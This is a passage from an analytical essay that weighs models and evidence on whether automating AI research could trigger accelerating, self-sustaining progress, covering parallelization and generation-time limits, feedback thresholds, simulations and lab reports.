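AI labour may also be unable to replace human labour in some parts of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI systems can do a share α. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them. If AI labour becomes unlimited but the number of people stays fixed, research effort can rise to at most

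(1 − α)^(−1/(1−0.61))

times what the people could achieve alone. That is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks, 370 times if it can do 90%, and 134,000 times if it can do 99%. The ceiling rises quickly partly because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. At 90% automation, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention.

On these figures, human-only tasks limit progress seriously early in automation but only weakly near the end. But Tadepalli deliberately leaves experimental compute out of the model, so a research programme could get past this ceiling and still run short of chips. The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity. If no task could make up for any other, 90% automation would allow only a tenfold gain.

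### Dividing the work among millions

Even if AI systems could do every task and had plenty of chips for experiments, a leading company would still have to find useful work for them all. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens. These estimates imply a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million.

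In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. More researchers help only if someone can split the problem into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

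The Jones equation already allows for duplicated work through λ. But as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers in the equation can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and repeat.

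Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at once. This technology includes simulators that allow many tests to run in parallel, and the systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. It can improve too, so the limit moves. Three outcomes are possible after automation:

- If the capacity for parallel work grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual condition on r still applies.
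- If it grows somewhat more slowly, progress can still accelerate, but less sharply.
- If it grows only fast enough to support steady exponential progress, automation raises the growth rate once and the acceleration ends.

In a simple version of the third case, the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, and the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows by q% for each 1% rise in efficiency. Once the workforce exceeds that number, progress accelerates only if r is above 1/q. If r is 1.4, q would have to exceed 0.71. We cannot infer anything about q from past data on r, because human research teams grew too slowly to test the limit.

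AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything existing copies have learned, and copies can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in capacity from this, but capacity would still be limited because a computation that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but shortening a single experiment takes faster chips or better methods.

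Nobody has measured how tight this limit is. Trammell suggests giving teams of AI agents of increasing size the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed period. If a thousand agents did little better than a hundred, most of the workforce of 20 million would add little. The test would also have to measure whether better coordination tools raised the number of agents that could work usefully.

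### Generation time

Even perfectly coordinated researchers must wait for a new model to be built before they can use it. Ord calls the time between rounds of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, which assumes that AI systems benefit from each tiny gain immediately. In reality, a company has to design, train and deploy a successor before a gain can contribute to the next one.

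The difference shows up in a simple case. If efficiency grows at the continuous rate dA/dt = A², starting from 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the same gain arrives in steps, each generation adds the square of the current level:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is much faster than exponential growth, since each generation multiplies efficiency by more than the last one did. But if each generation takes three months, efficiency is 1,806 times its starting level after a year and remains finite on every later date. As long as the generation time stays fixed, this is true whatever rule sets the size of the steps.

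In a continuous model, growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, for example if dA/dt = A · ln A. This happens only in a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and growth that does become infinite. When improvement comes in generations, strong feedback normally produces such faster-than-exponential but finite growth.

For efficiency to become infinite by some date, infinitely many generations must happen before then. Generation times must therefore approach zero fast enough that their sum is finite, as in Solomonoff's model, where each generation takes half as long as the last. Times of 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12/n) also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. When the sum is finite, even a fixed gain per generation is enough to make efficiency infinite.

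Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But these loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

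A worked example shows how much a minimum matters. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 0.72 times as long as the one before. That is the ratio for an r of 1.9 and a λ of 1. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, it stays there:

| Minimum generation time | Ten doublings (1,024 times) | Twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|
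| None | 20.6 months | 21.4 months |
| 1 month | 22.4 months | 32.4 months |
| 3 months | 34.4 months | 64.4 months |

Without a minimum doubling time, efficiency becomes infinite just after 21.4 months. A one-month minimum prevents this but delays the first thousandfold gain by less than two months, while a three-month minimum delays it by more than a year. Once the minimum takes effect, efficiency grows exponentially, doubling every one or three months depending on the minimum.

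A minimum generation time limits how many generations fit into a year, but not how much each one achieves. If each generation takes three months, four fit into a year, so efficiency rises 16-fold if each doubles it and 10,000-fold if each increases it tenfold. To bound the speed of improvement, a forecaster also needs a limit on the gain per generation, and past data give only a rough idea of that.

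Ord's result also means that infinite growth is hard to recognise from early data. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, efficiency would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, even though the first few months look like the start of growth to infinity.

### Which limit would bind first

The table compares these limits by how fast each would let efficiency double just after automation. It uses the earlier example of a thousandfold rise in research labour, starts from today's threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and holds experimental compute fixed. The parallel-work row assumes, for illustration, that companies can use only ten times today's effort. The last two rows assume a generation time of three months, because Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer.

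| Limit | Doubling time if λ = 1 | Doubling time if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience curve alone | 5.5 hours | 15 days |
| Parallel work, ten times today's effort | 23 days | 92 days |
| Experimental compute, σ = 0.83 | 22 days | 90 days |
| Experimental compute, σ = 0.71 | 47 days | 122 days |
| Three-month generations, each a doubling | 91 days | 91 days |
| Three-month generations, each a tenfold gain | 27 days | 27 days |

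Progress can be no faster than the limit with the longest doubling time allows. If λ is 1 and each generation doubles efficiency, that limit is the generation time. If λ is 0.4, a shortage of experiments matters at least as much. The experience curve is the loosest limit in both columns because it was estimated from gradual growth and contains nothing that would restrict a sudden jump.

Which limit is tighter can change as AI improves. With λ = 1, r = 1.2, σ = 0.83 and three-month generations that each double efficiency, generation time is at first the tighter limit by a factor of four. But with experimental compute fixed, extra AI labour adds less and less while ideas keep getting harder to find. The doubling time that the experiments allow therefore rises from 22 days to about 90 by the time efficiency has grown eightfold, which would take nine months. From then on, experimental compute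 is the tighter limit, and progress has slowed to today's pace by the time efficiency has grown about 32-fold.

Forethought argues that better algorithms proportionally reduce the compute that useful experiments need. If so, experimental compute becomes less of a limit over time, and generation time remains the binding constraint. The two biggest unknowns are therefore whether small experiments are informative enough and how short a generation can be.

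The third premise of the argument for a bound, that nobody can accumulate experience arbitrarily fast, therefore looks sound. But any estimate of the maximum rate has to come from evidence about experiments, coordination and training times. Companies could collect this evidence now, and Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times.

Three months is a poor estimate of the minimum generation time, because companies choose long training runs to get better models. They could shorten the runs, or keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again. If they cut the generation time to one month, while each generation was still a doubling and λ was 1, the generation limit in the table would fall from 91 days to 30. Experimental compute would then be the binding limit from the start if σ were 0.71, but not if it were 0.83.

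## Whether AI's contribution to its own research is enough to accelerate it

AI systems already write much of the code at leading AI companies, so part of the feedback loop is running well before full automation. According to the best public figures, the loop was too weak up to mid-2026 to sustain acceleration by itself, but these figures are rough, and plausible changes to them would reverse that conclusion. Even a loop too weak to sustain acceleration can make progress noticeably faster while companies keep adding staff and chips.

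### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

returns to research effort × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They put the returns to research effort, r, at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as the same proportional increase in computation would.

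They have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response must be for the product to exceed 1. Each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were estimating a fourfold gain. If AI's help went from nothing to fourfold over 16 points, each point added

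ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. To bring it to 1, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold, or r would have to be about 1.8.

### What the fourfold figure measures

The fourfold figure is roughly the median estimate from a March poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, described in the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure is very likely an overestimate. The estimates are also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted only up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than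 Opus 4.8, each point added less than 9% to output.

A fourfold gain in people's output is also a smaller gain in total research effort. With the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill gave to labour at OpenAI, it raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6. The table spreads this and other gains over the same 16 points:

| Evidence | Gain | Extra research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
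| METR survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4 times | 2% |
| Anthropic poll, with labour weighted at one third | 1.6 times | 3% |
| METR survey, high end | 2 times | 4% |
| Anthropic poll at face value | 4 times | 9% |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | 13% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 12 times | 15% |

The code figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, so it probably covers more than 16 points. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Even without a correction for this, the figure falls short of the threshold.

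Another way to estimate the response is from spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the amount of useful AI labour depends on how much computation the AI researchers use and how capable they are. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the effect on total research effort. Reaching the 15% threshold would therefore require a share of at least 50% if a point is worth 30% more labour, and 100% if it is worth 15%.

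Companies don't publish the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, but it is probably still small. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. If running AI researchers took 10% of research spending, each ECI point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The method relies on companies dividing their budgets efficiently, though, and a company that has only just discovered how useful coding agents are may be spending too little on them.

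These estimates are averages over more than a year, and the response has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the response began at zero and rose steadily over the 16 points until the total gain was fourfold, it would average 9% but end at 17%, above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would end at 9%. The average therefore doesn't rule out that the loop has recently become strong enough, and Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that it does.

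### Faster growth in efficiency lowers the threshold

An r of 1 comes from efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, and recent estimates of efficiency growth are higher. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish the variations below, which put other growth rates into their formula while research effort still triples:

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop with a fourfold gain |
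|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

With a fourfold gain, the loop becomes self-sustaining once efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. If the gain is only twofold, the loop is too weak to sustain itself even when efficiency grows tenfold a year, because its strength is then only 0.59.

The bottom row may be too favourable to acceleration, because part of the recent growth in efficiency may be the result of AI's help, which the calculation leaves out of research effort. If AI made researchers four times as effective within about a year, while other inputs tripled, effort grew twelvefold. With efficiency growing tenfold, r is then 0.93, and the threshold rises to about 17%. This is an extreme case, because the tenfold estimate dates from February 2026 and mostly describes earlier progress.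 But a calculation that uses a recent figure for efficiency should also use a recent one for effort.

The other reason is that the estimate of efficiency growth depends on the 6.5 figure for how many points computation adds. If analysts assume a lower figure, they get faster growth in efficiency, but each gain in efficiency is worth fewer points. The two changes cancel, so the threshold falls only if better algorithms really add more points each year.

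At 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in efficiency, threefold annual growth in efficiency adds about 7 points a year and tenfold growth adds 15. Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points from all causes, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, larger training runs contributed very little. That is possible at Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than outsiders had assumed. It would be harder to believe if a company's training runs grew fourfold a year.

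### Faster progress below the threshold

At present human labour and computing power are both growing quickly, and even a weak loop amplifies their effect. Better algorithms raise research effort, which leads to better algorithms, and each round adds less than the one before. If the strengths stay constant, progress settles at

growth rate of efficiency = r × (growth rate of other inputs) / (1 − strength of the loop)

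If r is 1 and other inputs triple each year, efficiency triples each year without a loop. With a loop strength of 0.56, efficiency would eventually grow about twelvefold a year. If the true response is 3% per ECI point, the loop strength is 0.19 and efficiency would eventually grow nearly fourfold a year.

So a company could see a large and lasting speed-up without self-sustaining acceleration. Progress would slow down again if the other inputs, staff and chips, stopped growing.

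### A simulation of full automation

The loop would be much stronger if AI systems replaced all the researchers at a company. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. The company's chips stay the same, and AI labour then grows as the software improves.

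The simulation repeatedly draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys of researchers and a simple model |
| Returns to research labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Computer vision data with five adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with the human brain |
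| Doublings of pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed duplication of work and weight of labour |

The returns fall to zero as the software approaches its limit. In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years of progress did. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60% and 20%, and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

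The "years" are years of overall progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of it. If hardware is fixed, software must therefore improve at an average of six times its recent pace to fit three years of progress into one, and 20 times to fit in ten.

If progress jumped once by the assumed initial speed-up and then stayed at its new pace, these chances would be almost the same as in the full simulation. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2x to 32x, which puts a 60% probability on more than 6x and 17% on more than 20x. Over a year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down seem to offset each other. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, compared with about 21% from the initial jump alone.

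The evidence for the initial jump is thin. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden converted this mean to 10 times for software. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the result for software was 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

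The median for the returns to labour starts from a measurement, but later steps change it a great deal:

| Step | Returns after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Estimate from data |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 | Compromise between two kinds of evidence |
| Post-training improves them further | 4 | Judgement |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
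| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
| Returns decline before full automation | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limit |

The upward and downward steps nearly cancel, so the final figure is close to the first, but it could easily have been different. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, the same calculation would give about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden also give a version that counts only gains in running efficiency, with returns of 1 to 2. It omits the last three steps, all of which lower the result.

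The room for improvement is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient. They allow for a further gain of 10,000 to 10 billion times because software could learn better than a brain, for example from cleaner data and more of it. They acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses.

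Their method also assumes that labour can make up for scarce experiments, with an elasticity of exactly 1, and that nobody pauses the work to check whether the systems are safe. Both assumptions raise the estimated chance of rapid progress, but the method also leaves out any growth in chips, which lowers it. In a variant where AI systems gradually speed up research before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%.

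Another variant includes the time needed to train each new model, and the results hardly change. But in this variant companies can halve training time whenever the pace of progress doubles, so there is no minimum time per generation. Forethought equates a year of recent progress with a tenfold rise in effective compute. If each generation took three months, making three years of progress in one year would require a 5.6-fold gain per generation. Making ten years of progress would require a gain of about 300-fold per generation, all from software. The 60% estimate could still hold with a three-month minimum, but the 20% estimate looks too high.

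### What the companies have observed

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

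A few weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. It also notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

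The two accounts can both be true. AI could help a company release models more often, or keep its capability index on trend as improvements get harder to find, without making the index rise faster. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after three more models had come out. But the report is better evidence about acceleration because, unlike his remarks, it rests on a measured trend.

Anthropic has more detailed evidence of AI's contribution. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a standard test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

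Gains like these can have a small effect on the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of a system until the other parts limit further progress. If two necessary processes each use half the computation, making one 52 times as efficient makes the whole system slightly less than twice as efficient. They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

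The same thing happens to organisations. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. If writing code had taken half of the time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast.

Judgement may limit AI's contribution more than review does. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often catch a mistake, but it would probably do worse than the researchers if it made all the decisions.

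At least one measure of AI capability has accelerated. Anthropic notes that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But larger training runs or better training data could have caused this, even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research.

How to interpret a steady trend in capability depends on how fast inputs grew. If staff and chips kept growing at their usual rates, an experience curve would predict a steady trend, because the extra effort would make up for harder problems. But if AI labour made total effort grow faster than before, the same trend would suggest that the extra labour adds little or that r is lower than the older data implied. For example, if efficiency still tripled each year while effort grew ninefold, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 0.5 instead of 1. The threshold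 would then double to about 31% per ECI point.

It is too early to draw that conclusion, because extra effort takes time to show. Suppose r is 1 and the growth of effort suddenly rises from threefold to ninefold a year. The Jones equation gives this increase in the growth rate of efficiency:

| Time since effort began growing faster | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 22% |
| 1 year | 80% | 41% |
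| 2 years | 98% | 71% |

Capability also depends on training computation, so the change in an index like Google's would be smaller still. Google's steady trend is evidence against a large acceleration before October 2026, but a modest acceleration lasting six months could easily have gone unnoticed. If the index stayed on trend for another two years while AI labour kept multiplying, it would be much harder to argue that there is a strong feedback loop.

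## Whether more capable researchers would follow a steeper curve

People of roughly constant ability produced every experience curve in the historical record. Boeing's workers, chip engineers and the developers of Stockfish differed from earlier generations in their tools, not their intelligence. Forecasts for AI mostly extend that record by treating AI systems as extra researchers of the same kind. If AI systems become much better at research than any person, the human slope may not apply to them, and the argument for a bound would lose its fourth premise. The limited evidence so far suggests that the best AI systems learn more from each experiment than experts do, at least on some tasks. That would speed up progress but might not make the curve steeper.

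### Four changes to one curve

Suppose human researchers improve a technology along the curve

A = E^0.5

where E is cumulative experience and A is efficiency, so a hundred times the experience gives ten times the efficiency. After 100 units of experience, when efficiency has reached 10, more capable AI researchers take over. They could change the curve in four ways:

- **Higher starting level:** they make better use of what people already know, and efficiency immediately jumps by a factor of 3.2.
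- **More learned per unit of experience:** each new unit teaches them as much as ten units taught people.
- **Steeper slope:** the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.75.
- **Later plateau:** people could never have raised efficiency above 100, but the AI researchers can reach 1,000.

| Efficiency after this much experience | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no plateau | 10 | 14 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
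| Higher starting level | 32 | 45 | 100 | 316 | 3,162 |
| More learned per unit | 10 | 33 | 95 | 315 | 3,162 |
| Steeper slope | 10 | 17 | 56 | 316 | 10,000 |
| People, plateau at 100 | 10 | 14 | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Later plateau, at 1,000 | 10 | 14 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |

After 10,000 units, a higher starting level, faster learning and a steeper slope all give nearly the same efficiency, so they couldn't be distinguished by a single comparison at that point. After a million units, AI researchers with the steeper slope are ten times ahead of people and their lead is still growing, whereas with a higher starting level or faster learning it stays at 3.2 times. A later plateau makes no difference until people would have stopped improving, so it can't be detected in early data.

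Faster learning also looks like a steeper slope at first. Just after the AI researchers take over, another 1% of experience raises efficiency by about 5%, compared with 0.5% for people. By the time experience reaches 1,000 units, the gain from another 1% has fallen to 0.55%. A forecaster who fitted a new slope to the first results would greatly overestimate later progress.

Faster learning still matters a lot for the speed of takeoff. In the Jones equation, it acts like a larger θ, which shortens every doubling but leaves r unchanged.

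### Extrapolating Fermi's pile

The economist Robert Lucas warned in the 1970s that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change the behaviour that produced it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this warning, known as the Lucas critique, to criticise forecasts of AI that extrapolate past growth. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. AI systems could reinvest their gains in the equivalents of all three, so Yudkowsky expects them to improve much faster than people have.

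Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the uranium pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because uranium releases about 0.6% of the neutrons after a delay. Counting only the immediate neutrons, the average was 0.9946. If that average had been 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

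A change of about 0.6% would therefore have made the reaction roughly 1,200 times as fast. Someone who only extended the graph of past neutron levels would have had no warning of this, but Fermi understood the process well enough to stop in time. Yudkowsky uses the example only to show that a smooth trend can give no sign of a coming threshold, and doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium.

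Yudkowsky attributes the opposing view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds. It has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without fizzling out or exploding, and switching from brains to chips gives no reason to expect that to change. The view also holds that a single AI system would contribute little compared with more than seven billion people, so growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper and did more of the work.

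Hanson still forecast extremely fast growth. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted in 1998 that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. In a related model by Hanson, the economy doubles in months because companies can run copies of human minds on computers, even though no mind in the model is more intelligent than existing people. Relying on past patterns therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff.

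The best reply on Hanson's side is that the research process has changed many times before. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites writing, printing and digital networks as better ways to preserve and share knowledge. Chip engineers have also designed each generation of chips on faster computers than the last. The historical slopes already reflect some of these changes. Forecasters who discarded the record whenever a new tool appeared would have only their own judgement to rely on.

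Yudkowsky can answer that people still used the same brains to understand the results and choose the next step, so these tools left an important part of research unimproved. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much faster research would go without that limit, or even that AI would do that work better. Yudkowsky also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which the return on cognitive work grows only as the logarithm of the amount of work. A thousand units of work would then return 6.908 units, and reinvesting them would raise the return to just 6.915.

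Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence of high returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. That suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce, though Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about natural selection, and what is difficult for natural selection may differ from what is difficult for engineers.

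The Lucas critique is a good reason to widen the range of possible slopes for AI. To show that the slope will be steeper, one would need to know how more capable researchers learn. Yudkowsky accepts a similar burden of proof and proposes that each side state its curve for returns on cognitive investment and say which historical observations would refute it.

### Ten-year-olds building robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) apply Wright's law to robots that build more robots. They estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. Each time robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Drawing on data from other industries, they expect this improvement to require between one and five doublings of the number of robots, which corresponds to learning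 rates between 50% and 13%. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes about two years at a 50% learning rate and nearly six at 13%.

Some of the figures in Davidson and Hadshar's range are based on units produced, while those from Bloom and colleagues are based on research spending. Davidson and Hadshar combine the two by assuming that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

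In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected to using the human learning rate. This reader's expectations were close to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The reader argued that a superintelligent system should need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost, because it could learn faster and would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience.

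One of the note's authors replied that a superintelligent system might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-time gain. If people would need 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, the system would need 10 billion. After that, costs would fall along the same curve as before.

The author estimated that the first doubling of production under superintelligence would be equivalent to a twentyfold rise. The figure should be elevenfold if the robots people had already built contributed only as much learning as before. With a learning rate of 21%, the first doubling would then cut costs by 55%, the second by 29% and the third by 24%, with later reductions approaching 21%.

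The reader then asked about less capable researchers. Suppose wealthy parents forced their mediocre ten-year-olds to build robots and paid for everything. The reader asked whether the children would suffer only a one-time tenfold penalty, so that their robots at a million a year would be as good and as cheap as Tesla's at 100,000 a year. The author thought the children would more likely get stuck, unable to make a working robot at all or to get the price below some very high level. This suggests that people might also reach a plateau that a superintelligent system would pass.

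The reader also predicted that data would show different slopes between car companies. The author agreed that slopes could differ for a while, because companies start from different levels of technology or learn different amounts from each car. But the author expected the slopes to converge over several orders of magnitude of production.

The author's main reason was that a permanently steeper slope would make AI's learning advantage over people keep growing as production rose, and the author didn't see why it should. Suppose efficiency rises as the cube root of production for people and as the square root for AI. AI then learns as much from building its first 100 robots as people learn from building their first 1,000, a ratio of 10. By the time AI has built a million, it has learned as much as people would from building a billion, a ratio of 1,000.

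The reader gave cases in which the difference between learners does become extreme. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge to carry a given weight at the first attempt, where ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Food scientists can detect a toxin and add a cooking step to remove it, a step that traditional cultures might have taken thousands of years to discover. The author replied that in these cases people had learned a better way to learn, the scientific method. That could be a very large one-time gain, or it could arrive gradually and look like a steeper slope. The author also conceded that AI might have a steeper slope if people learn less and less as a technology becomes more complex.

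Existing data don't settle the disagreement. Billon found large differences in slope between manufacturers, much as the reader predicted for car companies, but did not show that the more skilled manufacturers had steeper slopes or that the differences lasted. The case for convergence is strongest if people hand over once to AI systems whose ability then stays fixed. It is hard to see why the ratio of what such systems learn from each robot to what people learn would keep growing. If the AI systems keep improving, their improvement can keep raising that ratio. *The Industrial Explosion* doesn't cover that case, because it assumes AI labour that matches top human experts but doesn't surpass them.

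Some limits depend on the technology in use rather than on the skill of the people using it. Another reader pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a factory that relied on today's panels could not copy itself any faster. A third reader replied that future technology might avoid this limit, since plants such as duckweed can double within a day or two. More capable researchers could therefore raise a plateau by replacing the technology, even if they couldn't improve the existing one much.

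### When one-time gains repeat

Repeated one-time gains can have the same effect as a steeper slope. Suppose that each time AI software becomes twice as efficient, AI researchers also learn 20% more from each unit of research. A company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and useful research effort rises 2.4-fold. Progress would then accelerate if r is above 0.79 rather than 1, so the Stockfish estimate of 0.83 would be high enough.

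Davidson and Houlden made a rough allowance for this effect when they doubled their estimate of the returns to research labour.

Later ideas may also not always be harder for more capable researchers to find, contrary to Thorstad's analogy of fishing in a pond. Some ideas remain undiscovered because they were too difficult for everyone who tried to find them. A more capable AI system could find many of these easily, and its successor could find others that the first system missed. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are, and we can't work it out from data on human research.

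Under Sunehag's strict test for recursive self-improvement, each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and these gains must continue from one system to the next. If r is 1 and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. A successor must therefore learn more than twice as much from each hour of research to need fewer hours. If we measure work in computation instead of hours, any increase in learning per hour is enough, because each hour of the successor's research uses half as much computation.

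Progress can also speed up without passing this test if the amount of work done grows fast enough. Sunehag notes that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, recorded 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. A rapid rise in AI capability could therefore come from AI systems doing much more work, even if they learned no more from each hour than people do.

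### Learning from each experiment

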